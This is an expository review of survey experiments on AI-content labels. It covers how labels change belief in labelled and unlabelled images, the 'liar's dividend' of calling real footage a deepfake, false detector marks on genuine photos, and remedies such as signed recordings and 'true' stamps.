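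AI labels, like fact-checkers' warnings, reduce belief in the content they mark. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on misleading AI images lowered people's belief in the claims the images supported by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Other results about warnings might not carry over, because a warning states that a claim is false, while an AI label states only where a picture came from.

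*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tests how labels affect unlabelled pictures, and it is the experiment that most closely matches the worry about mandates. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, most of them political. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media. Some participants saw no labels, while the others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI images. All participants rated whether the events had really taken place.

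Either label lowered an AI image's rating by just under 0.3 standard deviations. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations higher than people who had seen no labels (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This increase is about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect on AI images.

Most of this rise may have been harmless. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by 0.024 for real photographs, which made people's judgements slightly more accurate. For unlabelled AI images, the rise was 0.011 and not statistically significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to establish whether the two effects differ.

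Other experiments disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, found that labelling some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic images, and explains this as two effects that cancel out. Labels suggested to people that unlabelled pictures were authentic, but also reminded them that synthetic pictures were circulating, which made them more sceptical of everything. If that explanation is right, the overall effect could shift in either direction as people get used to labels and the reminder weakens.

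*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) found that people who had seen disclosures explaining the visual elements of robot videos were still better at spotting computer-generated ones at the end of the survey, after the disclosures had stopped. Without help, participants correctly identified about 74.8% of the authentic videos but only 36.5% of the computer-generated ones. The disclosures raised overall accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. An explanation can teach viewers what to look for, which a bare "AI-generated" label does not do, but this may help less against a generator that leaves no visible flaws.

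Labeling AI images can also make misinformation without AI images more believable. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts that combined true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. When AI images carried labels, people were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with them, but they more often believed false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs and were less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true.

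Labels made people only slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this ability with d′, a statistic that is 0 for pure guessing, and found it was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Somebody with no bias towards either answer would be right about 59% of the time without labels and 58% with them. An adversary can exploit the shortcut without any AI, for example by posting a genuine photograph of one war under a caption about another.

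Labels also don't reliably protect people from the content that carries them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. An AI label made no significant difference to this effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. So people don't automatically assume that unlabeled text has a human author.

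### How much labelling is enough to do good

Pennycook and colleagues warned that if fact-checkers tag fewer than about a third of false headlines, the warnings increase belief in false news overall. The reasoning works for AI labels too. Let W be the amount by which a label lowers belief in a labelled fake, and I the amount by which it raises belief in an unlabelled one. If platforms label a share c of all fakes, average belief in fakes changes by (1 − c) × I − c × W. This is zero when

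c = I / (W + I).

Above that share, labels reduce belief in fakes on average, and below it they increase it.

| Experiment | W | I | Share of fakes that platforms must label to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, accuracy of headlines | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, willingness to share | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, using the rise for all unlabelled images | 0.092 | 0.019 | 17% |
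| Pawelczyk and colleagues, using the rise for unlabelled AI images only | 0.092 | 0.011 | 11% |

Platforms labelled 33% of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their audit. That rate is higher than any of the four figures, so labelling at that rate probably does more good than harm across all fakes. The estimate is rough because I probably grows with c. It becomes more reasonable to trust an unlabelled picture as more fakes carry labels.

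This average doesn't cover fakes from adversaries who run or train their own models. Those fakes carry no mark, so unless the platform identifies them by other means, they get the full rise I and avoid the drop W. On the evidence from Germany, the rise is one or two hundredths of the scale, far less than the probabilities would justify in an ordinary feed, where the chance that an unmarked item is synthetic drops from 30% to 8%. People seem to infer only weakly that unmarked items are more likely to be real, so the adversary gains little.

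That could change with years of reliable labels, which would give people better grounds for trusting unlabelled content. These experiments took about ten minutes and showed participants a handful of posts with labels that were new to them. The effect in a crisis might also matter more than the average effect, because the fakes that do the most harm then are the ones most people have no other way to check.

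### Genuine footage dismissed as AI

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a real recording for a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what someone gains by falsely calling real evidence a deepfake.

Politicians already dismiss real images as AI-generated. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph taken at Detroit's airport. News agencies had filmed thousands of people there. In September 2025, Trump said that a video of somebody throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although an official had already told reporters that it showed maintenance work. Trump added, half joking, that blaming AI might be a good response to anything really bad.

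Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians can keep support by calling true stories misinformation. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician saying something embarrassing, then saw the politician's supposed response. With written reports, politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, whether they stressed how hard it is to know what is true or accused opponents of a smear. With video, stressing uncertainty did not help, and there was only some evidence that blaming opponents did. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

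Video may no longer offer that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, point out that participants in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar with half of the videos, which would have made them harder to fool. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an unfamiliar American state politician slurring a speech, along with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a claim that the clip was a deepfake.

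| Average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, politician A | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, politician B | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Grohmann and colleagues estimate that falsely calling the video fake raised the politician's leadership ratings by 1.22 points compared with apologizing, but only 0.20 of that came from people's greater belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the harm done by apologizing, which confirms that the politician was drunk. The study could have separated the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing by also testing silence, as Schiff and colleagues did.

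Marking AI output makes it both harder and easier for a politician to dismiss a real video as fake. When most hosted models mark their output, it is less plausible that someone made an embarrassing video with an ordinary app, since such a video would probably carry a mark. But the politician can say that a hostile state made it with a private model, and no detector can rule that out. Every real operation of that kind makes the excuse more believable. A camera signature would disprove it, if the person who filmed the incident had a device that signs.

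### False marks on genuine content

A detector's mistake can discredit a real picture without a politician having to lie about it. In October 2023, the Israeli government published a photograph of a child's burnt body after the Hamas attack, and a free online detector classified it as AI-generated. Forensic specialists found no sign that it was, but the detector's result had already spread among people who wanted to deny the killings.

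That mistake came from forensic detection, but the systems that mandates rely on can also produce false marks, as with the politicians' images that led Google to update its detector. Meta at first labeled pictures that carried signs of AI use "Made with AI." According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, it hurriedly changed the label to "AI Info" after users complained that their images were wrongly labeled. A vaguer label leads to fewer false accusations but gives viewers less information.

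Viewers generally believe a wrong label. *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people think a person had been less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put false "AI-Generated" labels on a third of the human-made images that one group saw. This group did not judge the posts with human-made images significantly worse than the group that saw only correct labels, but each person saw only four falsely labelled images, so the test could have missed a modest effect. In focus groups before the survey, participants worried that a false label on a historic photograph could lead people to doubt events such as the Holocaust.

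An adversary could also get a real photograph falsely labeled as AI-generated by making a trivial AI edit to it. Stricter marking rules make this easier because more tools attach a mark.

### Doubt without any label

People often mistake real pictures for AI even without labels. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified 81.8% of AI-generated political images but only 64.1% of authentic ones, and they were especially likely to doubt authentic images that conflicted with their party's views. At those rates, in a feed of 1,000 images, 300 of them synthetic, people would suspect 245 synthetic images and 251 genuine ones, so about half of their suspicions would be wrong.

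Such mistakes hurt news outlets. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Believing an image was synthetic reduced people's interest in the outlet's newsletter and their opinion of its quality by about 10 percentage points, even when they were wrong. Labeling the AI images did little to correct mistakes about which pictures were real.

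The evidence that labelling deepens this distrust is weak. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that a label made people consider the text less accurate but did not make them more worried about misinformation in general. Grohmann and colleagues likewise found that a politician's false claim of a deepfake did not reduce trust in the media. People who believed the claim trusted the media less, but they may already have distrusted it.

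In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, one group saw labels on every AI image and on no human-made image. Yet 67% of that group said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some human-made images were falsely labelled. The questions may have prompted these answers, but a platform that labelled everything correctly would probably still face complaints about missing and false labels.

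### Remedies and their measured effects

The best-tested remedy for false assurance is to label genuine content as well. Pennycook and colleagues gave a third group "FALSE" stamps on 12 of the 16 false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true ones. That left four false and four true headlines unstamped, so an unstamped headline was again equally likely to be true or false. People were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 36.2% when only false headlines had stamps and 29.8% when none did. The share who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%.

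Signed recordings could serve the same purpose as the "TRUE" stamps. If cameras signed 80% of the genuine items in the ordinary feed, 14 genuine items and 6 synthetic ones would have neither a mark nor a signature. The chance that such an item was synthetic would be 30%, the same as before any marking or signing. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose signed metadata supports it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label, which their experiment did not include.

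A simpler option is to tell people what a missing mark means, for example with a notice that says "origin unknown". None of the label experiments above tested such a notice. The closest evidence is discouraging, because 38% of participants in the stamp experiment misread unstamped headlines even though the instructions explained them. But participants read those instructions only once, and a notice on the post itself might work better. Until signing spreads, the notice would also have to appear on nearly every genuine picture, so people might soon ignore it.

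Changing the wording of the AI label seems to make less difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the labels "Misleading" and "AI-generated" lowered ratings equally, which suggests that people react more to the presence of a label than to its text. In Lin and Zhang's study of 433 readers of science posts, disclosing that AI had written a post made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. According to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), Lin and Zhang propose adding a second line to the label on the status of the information, but this idea still needs testing.

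Labelling genuine content disadvantages people who can't get the label. In the experiment with both stamps, willingness to share true headlines that had no stamp fell from about 40% to 35%. With pictures, the people affected would be those whose phones can't sign them.
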